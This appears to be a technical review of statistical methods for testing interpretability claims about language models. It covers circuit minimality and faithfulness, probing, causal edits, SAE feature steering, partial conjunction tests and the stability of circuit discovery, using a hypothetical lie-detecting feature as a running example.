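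If a circuit were presumed not to be minimal until shown otherwise, a researcher would have to show that every edge matters. This is an intersection-union test within a single criterion, so it would need no correction for the number of edges, but it would have much less power. With 95% power for each edge and independent tests, a perfectly minimal circuit with 37 edges would pass only 15% of the time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a version of the IOI circuit with 1,041 edges. Each edge would need about 99.98% power for that circuit to pass 80% of the time.

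Each edge in a circuit could matter only because of what else the circuit contains. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimality. The weakest requires that removing at least one component breaks the circuit's faithfulness, and a stronger one requires this of every component. The strongest, cardinal minimality, requires that no smaller faithful circuit exist. Two papers that both report a "minimal" circuit may therefore have shown very different things.

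### Comparisons with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ran two more flexible tests. In these, as is usual, the null hypothesis is that the circuit falls short, and the circuit passes only if the test rejects it. For the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. The partial necessity test makes the same comparison for the damage caused by removing the circuit. Each test uses 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level.

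The discovered circuits did much better on the flexible tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. This still held for all but docstring when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. Three of the four therefore pass every flexible test, although none passes every strict one.

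Even very large random circuits can be easy to beat, because they often lack some essential edges. If a task depends on 20 such edges, and a random circuit includes each with an independent probability of 90%, it contains all 20 only 12% of the time. A small circuit that includes all 20 can therefore beat most of the large random ones.

The flexible tests have the opposite weakness to the strict ones, because they can easily miss a good circuit. Beating 95 of 100 random circuits gives a p-value of 0.058, so a pass takes at least 96 wins. A circuit that is truly better than 95% of random circuits gets that many only 44% of the time. If both tests use separate random circuits and both true proportions are 95%, the circuit passes both 19% of the time. (These figures are new calculations from the paper's settings.)

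| True share of random circuits beaten | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | under 1% |
| 95% | 44% | 19% |
| 97% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | over 99% | 99% |

Docstring's one failure could therefore be a false negative. Using more random circuits would reduce this risk. With 200 random circuits, a circuit that beats 95% of them would pass each test about 80% of the time, and Shi and colleagues report that their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. However, more random circuits would not reduce the error from having few inputs.

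A pass on partial necessity is also less informative than it seems. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from an altered prompt, removing the entire model did *less* damage than removing the circuit for IOI and greater-than. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros, and they concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the rest of the model scored uniformly low after a circuit was removed, whichever method had found the circuit, even though the methods differed in how faithful their circuits were. On two question-answering benchmarks, the rest of the model scored about the same as randomly constructed circuits. Partial necessity adds little to a joint test if nearly every candidate circuit meets it.

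### What four discovered circuits can show

No discovered circuit passed the equivalence test, so none could pass all three strict tests, regardless of the other two results. The joint result therefore doesn't show how often circuits that meet one criterion also meet another. Without the equivalence test, the induction circuit passes both remaining tests, but one success among four circuits is very little evidence about circuits in general.

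The four circuits are standard benchmarks, not a random sample of published circuits. Two come from very small models, and two share the same model. Even in a random sample, zero passes out of four would be compatible with a true pass rate of up to 53%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

The synthetic circuits show that the independence and minimality tests can pass a correct circuit, but not how often they would pass an incorrect one. A researcher could measure that by damaging a Tracr circuit, for example by deleting one edge or adding a useless one, and counting how often each test detects the damage.

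The choice of criteria can also change which circuits look best. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the IOI, greater-than and docstring circuits with their models on a million pairs of normal and altered prompts each, and looked at the worst cases. They measured the KL divergence between each circuit's predictions and its model's, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The largest divergences were 14.6 for IOI, 12.1 for docstring and 5.3 for greater-than. IOI did especially badly when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. Greater-than, which had failed every strict test, gave the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases.

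A worst-case criterion needs its own sample size. With 59 independent inputs, there is a 95% chance that the largest observed difference exceeds the true 95th percentile, so a researcher can use that difference as an upper bound on the percentile. Using the sample's 96th percentile instead gives a tighter bound but requires 1,282 inputs, according to a calculation by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso.

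### Joint evaluations since 2025

Later work covers more circuits and larger models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied the three criteria of Wang and colleagues to models with three to four billion parameters. The models labelled sentences after seeing a few examples with arbitrary labels, and the score was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In the main model, keeping 79 heads and resampling the rest at the final position lowered the score from 1.14 to 0.67 with rare words as labels (59% preserved) and from 0.55 to 0.27 with symbols (49%). A random set of about the same size preserved almost nothing. An expanded set of 189 heads scored higher than the intact model.

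Gao and Gao treat the larger set as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. But by the original definition of faithfulness, scoring too high counts against a circuit as much as scoring too low, so a test would need both an upper and a lower margin. They also tested completeness in a different sense, by checking that their groups of heads had the expected effects on new prompts. They did not show minimality. Removing any single head from the main model caused a drop of at most 0.14, and they did not run the original test, in which a head can count as necessary once others have been removed. The three criteria have the same names as in 2022, but the combined results don't show that the circuit passes the original tests.

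Minimality is easier to determine for small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour into fewer connections. It reports 5,952 tests that checked every subset of 19 of the resulting circuits, each with at most 13 edges, for a smaller faithful circuit. This exhaustive search replaces the sampling in the earlier completeness and minimality tests, but it covers only the chosen inputs and a model that was changed to make the search possible.

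Negative results have also become more informative. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences of rare or common words from five models. They found no reliable evidence that circuits extracted from one frequency range worked better on that range. As with the strict tests, this is a failure to reject a null hypothesis, but they took two precautions that Shi and colleagues had not. They reported that their test had 80% power only for an accuracy advantage of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also trained small transformers to use two different mechanisms and checked that their method could tell the mechanisms apart. Readers can therefore judge which differences the study could have missed.

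Some joint evaluations now include task specificity. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) scores circuits on faithfulness, on how much removing them harms performance on the target task, and on how much it harms performance on other tasks, with extra weight on small circuits. Reporting the three scores separately would let a reader apply a joint test, whereas an average could hide a failure on one.

Li and Subramani provide the clearest example of circuits that meet some criteria but fail others. Their circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent and mostly necessary but not specific to their tasks. Their circuits of individual MLP neurons were both necessary and specific, since removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did. But these circuits were not consistent, as the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's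 examples made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit with one method and 4.5% with the other.

Requiring more consistency did not make the neuron circuits meet all three criteria. When Li and Subramani kept only neurons that recurred in at least 85% of examples, hardly any were left, and necessity fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. Each kind of circuit met only two of the three criteria, so a study that tested only two could have reported success with either kind. Li and Subramani also found preliminary evidence that circuits built from features do not solve the problem.

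## Do the features that respond to a concept also control the behaviour?

Li and Subramani's circuits met some criteria and failed others, and features may do the same. If features that respond to a concept rarely affect the corresponding behaviour, few candidates will meet both criteria and many will meet only one. Most failures on the joint test will then be correct, and a larger sample would only confirm them.

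Suppose a team tests 1,000 features, of which 100 are selective for lies and 100 affect lying. It uses two independent tests with 80% power at the 5% level. What the results mean depends on how far the two groups of 100 overlap. (This is the relationship between the criteria across features, not the correlation in noise that changes joint power.)

| Features that meet both criteria | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | False share of accepted claims | Selective features failing the causal test: share with no effect |
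|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 9.8 | 88% | over 99% |
| 10 (unrelated criteria) | 6.4 | 9.2 | 59% | 98% |
| 80 | 51.2 | 3.8 | 7% | 54% |

In every row, the joint test has a 64% chance of accepting a feature that meets both criteria, and at most a 5% chance of accepting any other feature. But if only two features meet both criteria, a selective feature that fails the causal test almost certainly has no effect on the behaviour. If 80 features meet both, nearly half of the selective features that fail do have an effect, which the test missed.

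The team can't tell from a low pass rate which row it is in. If 25% of selective features pass the causal test, the share with a real effect is (0.25 − 0.05)/(power − 0.05). That share is 27% if the test has 80% power and 80% if it has 30% power.

### Properties that probes can read

Researchers first studied this question with probes. Hewitt and Liang measured a probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. A linear probe for part-of-speech tagging had a selectivity of 26.0 points. Selectivity was much lower when probes had to find the word that each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, a selectivity of only 6.6 points. A small neural network did slightly worse on the real task (92.3%) than on the control task (93.0%).

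High selectivity still doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses certain properties by removing them from its final layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no such classifier did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The intact model got 94% of words right, but the task was easy because the words were visible in the input.

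| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
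| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

At this layer, a probe easily detects phrase boundaries, but removing them does no harm. Removing dependency labels does the most damage, but the procedure deleted up to 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting that many at random did almost as much. The damage is therefore weak evidence that the labels themselves matter.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not correlate with importance (p = 0.871). Recalculated from their table, the correlation depends on how accuracy and importance are measured. The rank correlation between raw probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction is close to zero. It is 0.77 if accuracy is measured as the improvement over always predicting the most common label, and 0.52 if the damage from random removal is also subtracted from the loss. With six properties, a rank correlation must reach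 about 0.89 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level, so there are too few properties to tell whether accuracy and importance are correlated.

The original method also removed too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three. They then tried mean projection, which deletes only one direction per label. Word prediction fell to 79% without dependency labels and 65% without fine parts of speech, while random removal had almost no effect.

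Only part of speech and dependency structure appear in both the control-task and the removal experiments. All the figures below are in percentage points:

| Measure | Part of speech (fine) | Dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Probe selectivity (Hewitt and Liang) | 26.0 | 6.6 |
| Loss after removal (Elazar and colleagues) | 81.8 | 87.1 |
| The same loss, beyond random removal | 44.2 | 5.3 |
| Loss beyond random removal, mean projection (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | 28.5 | 14.5 |

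Once the random control is subtracted, Hewitt and Liang's probes and the removal experiments both rank part of speech above dependency. This is weak support for a link, since two rankings of two items agree half the time by chance. The probes also used ELMo's first layer, while the removal experiments used BERT's last. The dependency tasks differed too, since the probes had to find the related word and the removal experiments deleted the name of the relation.

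A team also cannot use the same control to test both whether features respond to a concept and whether they control behaviour. Elazar and colleagues point out that a probe solves a control task by recognising individual words, so deleting the directions it uses would remove information that BERT needs to predict any word. Control tasks can also mislead when a team tests only whether features respond to a concept. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

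### Edits that do too little or too much

A causal test can also fail because its edit is poor. Canby and colleagues measured the quality of such edits in BERT, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject and not with a nearby noun, such as "the boy with the keys" with the verb left out. They edited the subject's number (singular or plural), then used validation probes to read the number of both nouns.

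Their completeness and selectivity scores use the total variation distance, which for a property with two values is just the difference between two probabilities:

- Completeness of an edit that flips the property = 1 − (distance between the probe's prediction and certainty in the new value)
- Completeness of an edit that removes a property with k values = 1 − k/(k − 1) × (distance between the probe's prediction and equal probabilities)
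- Selectivity = 1 − (distance between the predictions for the other property before and after the edit) / (largest distance possible)

For example, if the probe gives the new value a probability of 0.9 after a flip, completeness is 0.9. If the probe still gives one value a probability of 0.9 after an intervention meant to remove the concept, completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probability that the nearby noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

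These are the results for the final layer, with each method at the strength that gave the best combined score:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, flips | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, flips | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear, flips | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| PGD | nonlinear, flips | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| INLP (used in amnesic probing) | linear, removes | 0.33 | 0.78 |
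| RLACE | linear, removes | 0.30 | 0.78 |

A rule requiring 0.8 on both measures would reject all six methods, and one requiring 0.7 would accept only AlterRep. With every method, selectivity eventually falls as the edits get stronger. An earlier workshop paper, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024), likewise found that no leading method consistently satisfied both criteria.

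In the 2024 manuscript, AlterRep led on combined score only in layers 10 to 12, and the nonlinear methods led in layers 1 to 9. The version that Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 concludes that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

An incomplete edit of F would make a real causal effect look too small, and an unselective edit would make its own side effects look like F's. Both problems produce false negatives that more prompts would not fix. However, the removal methods' low completeness may partly be an artefact. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes could not be trained on examples of successful removal.

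Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, report higher combined scores on these measures for Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M with a newer edit that needs no probe. It moves the activation in whatever direction most favours the desired next word over the original one. But a direction derived from the output is certain to be effective at changing the output, so the edit's success is little evidence that the features that *respond* to a property control anything.

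Two behaviours may be distinguishable in a model's activations but hard to change separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model's activations distinguished going along with a user from agreeing on the facts, but a steering vector changed both. The paper notes that editing individual attention heads might separate them.

### Input and output scores

The most direct evidence about single features comes from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They sampled 100 SAE features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that its direction most favours when projected straight onto the model's vocabulary. They then calculated two scores:

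- Input score: in each text that strongly activates the feature, find the token on which it is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list.
- Output score: amplify the feature after a neutral prompt and take the listed token that the model now ranks highest. The score is the rise in that token's probability, weighted by its rank.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. A layer-8 feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced sentences about hair. Even the features that scored high on both often steered the model towards associated words. One whose top token was "contact" made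 the model write about "lenses".

Selecting features by output score improved steering. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the 9B model's average score on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9-fold) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2-fold). They describe the improvement as nearly threefold, but that is relative to lower scores that the benchmark's creators had reported. Prompting alone scored 1.075 at layer 20.

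The low overlap may not carry over to a feature like F. Both scores depend on one list of words, but a lie can consist of any words. A feature active on every lie and nothing else could meet criterion 1 perfectly and still have an input score near zero. The middle layers had low scores on both measures, which could mean their features do little or a word list describes them badly.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) studied a broader behaviour, refusal, in *Look Before You Steer*. For each SAE, they took the 300 features whose activity differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text, then kept those that noticeably shifted the model's output. They kept 75 at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, 113 in Qwen3-8B, and all 300 in Llama-3.1-8B. They kept exactly 100 in each of the other Gemma-2 conditions, which looks like a cap. Amplification raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage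 points for 73 of the 75 layer-20 Gemma features and all 300 Llama features. Between 24% and 100% of the responsive features therefore also controlled refusal, depending on the model.

Those figures are probably too favourable for a claim like the one about F. The study did not use steering with random directions as a control, so some features may have worked only because any large disturbance would have. Khan and colleagues also left side effects for later work. Results from steering deception features are similarly mixed, since it stopped deceptive answers in Qwen3-4B but not in Llama 3.3 70B.

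Testing only the features that respond most strongly to a concept can exclude features that also control the behaviour. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that most features selected by correlation steered weakly and a few steered strongly. In Gemma-2 9B, the most useful feature ranked below features that steered weakly. A team that ran causal tests only on its ten most responsive features could miss it and conclude that no feature meets both criteria.

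It is also possible to overestimate overlap. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that damage to comprehension and damage to production rose together across parts of three models, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.48. The paper attributes this to calculating both scores from the same next-word probabilities. To estimate how often two criteria hold together, a team needs measurements that don't share a component.

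### Ablation and steering can disagree

So far "control" has covered both ablating a feature and steering with it, but a feature can pass one test and fail the other. Setting a feature to zero does nothing on inputs where it is already zero, so a feature that is never active on lies cannot pass an ablation test on lies. It could still pass a steering test, because steering forces it to be active.

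Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a small artificial model in which steering a feature can affect a concept that the feature never responds to. The model stores 22 concepts in eight dimensions, so some concepts share a direction with opposite signs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) typically learns one feature for such a pair, and that feature is active only for the positive concept. Its direction also matches the negative concept almost perfectly, apart from its sign, but ablating the feature has no effect on that concept because the feature is never active for it. Steering in the negative direction still raises the output for the negative concept, by 143 to 310 times the average change in the other concepts' outputs.

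Bal calls a feature "read-inert" if it is never active for its concept and "write-inert" if steering with it does not move the concept. All five clear dissociations were read-inert features that moved the concept when used for steering. None was the case that would worry F's team most, a feature that is reliably active but cannot change the behaviour.

Inert features were less common than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, up to 77% of features that passed a standard test of similarity to a known concept were inert in a poorly trained SAE. That percentage is based on all 22 matched features, most of which had not passed the test. In a later run, 18 features passed and three of them were inert. In a well-trained SAE, two of 22 were inert.

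Bal's check on a real model was small, covering 83 concepts at one layer of GPT-2 small with a looser similarity threshold. Seven features passed and one of them was inert, so the exact 95% interval for the true rate of inert features among those that pass runs from under 1% to 58%. Ablating the median feature changed words related to its own concept only 1.6 times as much as words related to the other concepts. The paper reports no separation of reading from writing in GPT-2, so for now that result has been shown only in the artificial model.

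Evidence from larger models supports treating suppression and amplification separately. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) identifies concepts from the signs of several hundred activation dimensions. Flipping those signs made words for the concept less likely in all the models tested, while flipping random dimensions had no effect. Forcing the signs further towards the concept also had no effect, and producing the concept required a separate set of directions.

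### Do different layers read and write?

Overlap may be low because features in different layers have different roles. In Arad and colleagues' data, input scores were high in the first half of each model and output scores were high in the last third. If early features detect a concept and later ones control the behaviour, requiring each feature to do both would reject real parts of the mechanism.

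Several studies found that the best layer for reading a concept is often not the best for controlling behaviour, but the best reading layer doesn't always come first. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared three architectures that handle several media, such as text and audio. Steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through each model. Probes worked best anywhere from 29% of the way through to the last layer, so in at least one model the best reading layer came after the best steering layer. Elazar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in BERT when they hid the words it had to predict. Removing coarse part-of-speech information harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read that information accurately only towards the end of the model.

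Other results suggest that reading and control are related. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a correlation of 0.51 between a measure of how readable a concept was and how well steering worked, across 130 measurements and after controlling for layer. In speech models, though, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found correlations across layers ranging from −0.29 to 0.64, depending on the model, the property and the steering method.

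Depth also does not explain much of the variation between features. When Arad and colleagues considered only late-layer features, selecting by output score still raised their measure of steering success from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Khan and colleagues found that refusal was *harder* to steer in later layers. In Gemma-2 9B, 3% of the selected features could not reach the target at layer 20, compared with 46% at layer 36.

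Even if the division of labour is real, it accounts for only some failures. A detector that the model uses should pass an ablation test, because removing it deprives later layers of the information. It doesn't have to pass an amplification test, since the "primary" feature can be a good detector even if amplifying it doesn't make the model say "primary". It is therefore reasonable to require that the same feature, F, respond selectively to lies and that ablating it reduce lying. Requiring that amplifying F also cause lies would test a further claim, which F's team did not make.

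The main exception is redundancy. When other components can take over, as they did in the IOI circuit, ablating a detector may do little even though the model normally uses it. The effect of an edit can also fade in later layers. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer where probes worked well left behaviour unchanged because the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers carried the effect through to the output. A failed test at one layer would justify rejecting the claim that this layer's feature controls the behaviour by itself, but not the claim that the model uses the concept.

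A team that suspects one feature detects lies and another contributes to lying can test this directly. It would have to show that an early feature R is selective for lies, that ablating R makes a later feature W less active on lies, and that ablating W reduces lying. The third test lowers joint power. The search is also much larger, because 1,000 candidates in each of two layers make a million possible pairs, so the team has to choose R and W using data that it keeps out of all three tests.

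## How should consistency be tested?

The third criterion for F is that its selectivity for lies and its causal effect on lying both hold across wordings and datasets. This could mean that they hold on average across contexts, in most contexts, or in every context. Each claim needs its own test, and the same data can support one claim and contradict another.

Suppose the team ablates F on five datasets. Deception falls by 25, 20, 20 and 15 percentage points on four of them and rises by 10 points on the fifth. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points. (This and the other calculations below without a named source are worked examples. They use one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

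| Claim: ablating F reduces deception... | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| on average over datasets like these | t-test on the five results | 0.04 |
| on at least four of the five | partial conjunction test | 0.003 |
| on all five | intersection-union test | 0.98 |

The first claim needs a model in which the effect itself varies between contexts:

measured effect in a context = average effect + that context's deviation + sampling noise

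If the deviations have variance τ², individual prompts have variance σ², and the team uses n contexts with m prompts each, the variance of the estimated average is (τ² + σ²/m)/n. Adding prompts to each context shrinks only the σ² term. A t-test on the five results accounts for both kinds of variation. The average is 14 points with a standard error of 6.2, so t is 2.26. The claim extends to other datasets only if these five resemble a random sample of them. It can be true even if ablating F makes the model lie more on some datasets, as it does on the fifth.

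The intersection-union test uses the largest p-value, which comes from the fifth dataset. Passing on all five would still not have shown that F works on every dataset. If the five were a random sample and the tests made no errors, the team could be 95% confident only that F works on more than 55% of datasets, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Showing with the same confidence that F works on more than 95% would take 59 successes out of 59.

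### At least r of n contexts

Benjamini and Heller introduced a general test for the middle claim in 2008. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing*, describe it as ignoring the r − 1 smallest p-values and applying an ordinary meta-analysis to the remaining n − r + 1. The simplest version uses the Bonferroni correction:

p-value for "at least r of n" = (n − r + 1) × (r-th smallest p-value)

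The combined p-value for the claim that a result holds in at least four of the five datasets is twice the fourth-smallest individual p-value, or 2 × 0.00135 = 0.0027. If the result must hold in all n datasets, the combined p-value is the largest individual one, as in the intersection-union test. If it must hold in only one, the combined p-value is n times the smallest, which is the usual correction.

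The probability that this test accepts a false claim is at most α. If the claim is false, at most r − 1 contexts have a real effect, so we can set aside r − 1 contexts that include all of these and leave n − r + 1 with no effect. The test accepts the claim only if at least r p-values are at or below α/(n − r + 1), so at least one of those p-values must come from the remaining contexts. Each remaining context has a probability of at most α/(n − r + 1) of producing one, so the probability that any of them does is at most α. The contexts don't have to be independent.

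*Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (2021) lists versions of the partial conjunction test that combine p-values in other ways, including Fisher's method. These can be more powerful, but the combining method has to be valid for whatever dependence exists between the contexts. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) recommends the partial conjunction test for comparing two language-processing algorithms on several datasets, as a compromise between showing that one algorithm is better on at least one dataset and showing that it is better on all of them.

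If F works on all five datasets, and each separate test is independent with 80% power at the 5% level, the power for each claim is:

| Claim | Threshold for each p-value | Power of each test | Power for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.05 | 80% | 33% |
| At least four | 0.025 | 70% | 53% |
| At least three | 0.017 | 64% | 75% |

To have 80% power to show that F works on at least four datasets, the team would need about 38% more data in each dataset, compared with 82% more to show that it works on all five. But if F really fails on one dataset, the power to show that it works on at least four is only about 25%, because the other four all have to pass at the stricter threshold.

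The stricter threshold is necessary because a team that accepted the claim whenever four results had p-values below 0.05 could have a false positive rate of nearly 10%. This happens when F has large effects on three datasets and none on the other two, since either of those two could produce the fourth result by chance.

The team can test r = 1, then r = 2, and so on, stopping at the first failure, without choosing r in advance. The last r that passed is a 95% lower confidence limit on the number of contexts where F works, but it doesn't identify those contexts. Heller (2012), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, points out that this kind of lower limit was already part of the 2008 method.

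That matters for F because it must show both selectivity and a causal effect. Even if each holds on at least four of the five datasets, both might hold together on only three. To show that both hold on the same four, the team should take the larger of the two p-values within each dataset and apply the partial conjunction test to those five values. If all the tests are independent and both effects are real on every dataset, the power for this claim is about 18%. Requiring both results on all five datasets would lower it to 11%.

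### Repeated prompts from one template

Researchers often generate hundreds of prompts by putting different names or objects into a few templates. Prompts from one template share its wording, so if F happens to work unusually well with that wording, it will do so on all of them. These prompts are repeated measurements of F in one context, and adding more of them doesn't show how well F works with other wordings.

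As with the reworded prompts earlier, treating these as independent makes the p-values too small. If ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between templates, the true variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the team calculates. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level would then wrongly conclude that F has an average effect over templates. It assumes a large number of templates.

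| Prompts per template | False positives if ρ = 0.1 | False positives if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 24% |
| 50 | 25% | 37% |
| 200 | 36% | 43% |

The rate rises towards 50% as the team adds prompts to each template, since eventually any chance difference from zero looks significant.

The simplest remedy is to average the results within each template and then test those averages. A limited budget is better spent on new templates than on more prompts from the old ones. If ρ = 0.1, a set of 1,000 prompts is equivalent to about 48 independent prompts when it comes from five templates and about 526 when it comes from 100.

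Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured consistency separately across all prompts and within families of prompts. For each of four tasks, they made 50,000 prompts in 1,000 families of 50, with each family sharing a template, a set of demonstrations or a rule. They selected features that were active on at least 90% of all prompts, and on at least 90% of the prompts in at least 90% of the families. The second condition is a claim about most contexts, but they applied it as a cutoff, not a statistical test.

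### Circuits found from different data

A circuit can also be inconsistent because repeating the search finds different components. Shi and colleagues took each circuit as given, so their tests could not detect this. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search many times for three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

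| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average share of inputs where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the inputs | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Part of the variation comes from the models themselves. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 Small, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was often about half its average. When they used a common approximation instead, the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Changing the search settings could matter more than changing the data. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two of the seven circuits had a Jaccard index below 0.1 with the most typical circuit.

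The low overlap under bootstrap resampling is hard to interpret. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 may reflect some other difference between the experiments, such as the number of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. This standard is much harder for small circuits to meet. Some of the circuits they found in the Llama model had only six or seven edges, and two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of 6/8, or 0.75. In a large circuit, dozens of edges could change and the index could still exceed 0.8.

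### Do defensible choices lead to the same claim?

Circuits with different edges might still support the same description of how a model works. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this in a preregistered study of the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool would file the same statement about a circuit.

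The study combined search methods, ablation methods, replacement inputs, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompt variants and random seeds, all taken from published implementations. This gave 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a claim. In the others, no circuit met the size threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and where in the model most of it lies.

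| What the two analysts have in common | Pairs of statements that disagree |
|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The most common statement, that the behaviour depends on many components in early layers, accounted for 41% of the claims. The next most common, that it depends on a few components in late layers, accounted for 28%. Even under the loosest standard, Mahale had required one statement to account for at least 80% of the claims.

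Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, but the 27.1% figure understates the disagreement that remains among smaller circuits. At each size from 10 to 2,000 edges, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges gave the same statement, and so did random circuits of those sizes.

Discovered circuits were still more stable than random ones of the same size, with 27.5% of pairs disagreeing, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. (The statement behind these figures includes a size category, which makes little difference once size is fixed.) This advantage came from circuits with up to 200 edges. Larger random circuits touch nearly every component, so they rarely or never disagree.

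These percentages depend on the chosen specifications, which are not a random sample of what analysts do. More than half of the claims came from one of the four evaluation metrics, because most circuits failed the other three. More importantly, the study covers only one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared, so nobody knows whether larger models would show more or less disagreement.

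### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for structural disagreement, which is that many sets of edges may carry out the same computation, so searches that return different edges need not have found different mechanisms. In the largest model they studied, Pythia-1.4b, three searches using words from the same frequency range had only 21% to 27% of their edges in common. Yet across the five models, circuits tested on the data from another search kept 99% to 102% of their original accuracy on average. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five input conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

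Mahale replies that this doesn't explain the disagreement in the IOI study, because the circuits there didn't behave alike. Two circuits agreed about which examples they got right or wrong 60.3% of the time, but they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale's kappa was 0.015, which implies that 59.7% agreement was expected by chance. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

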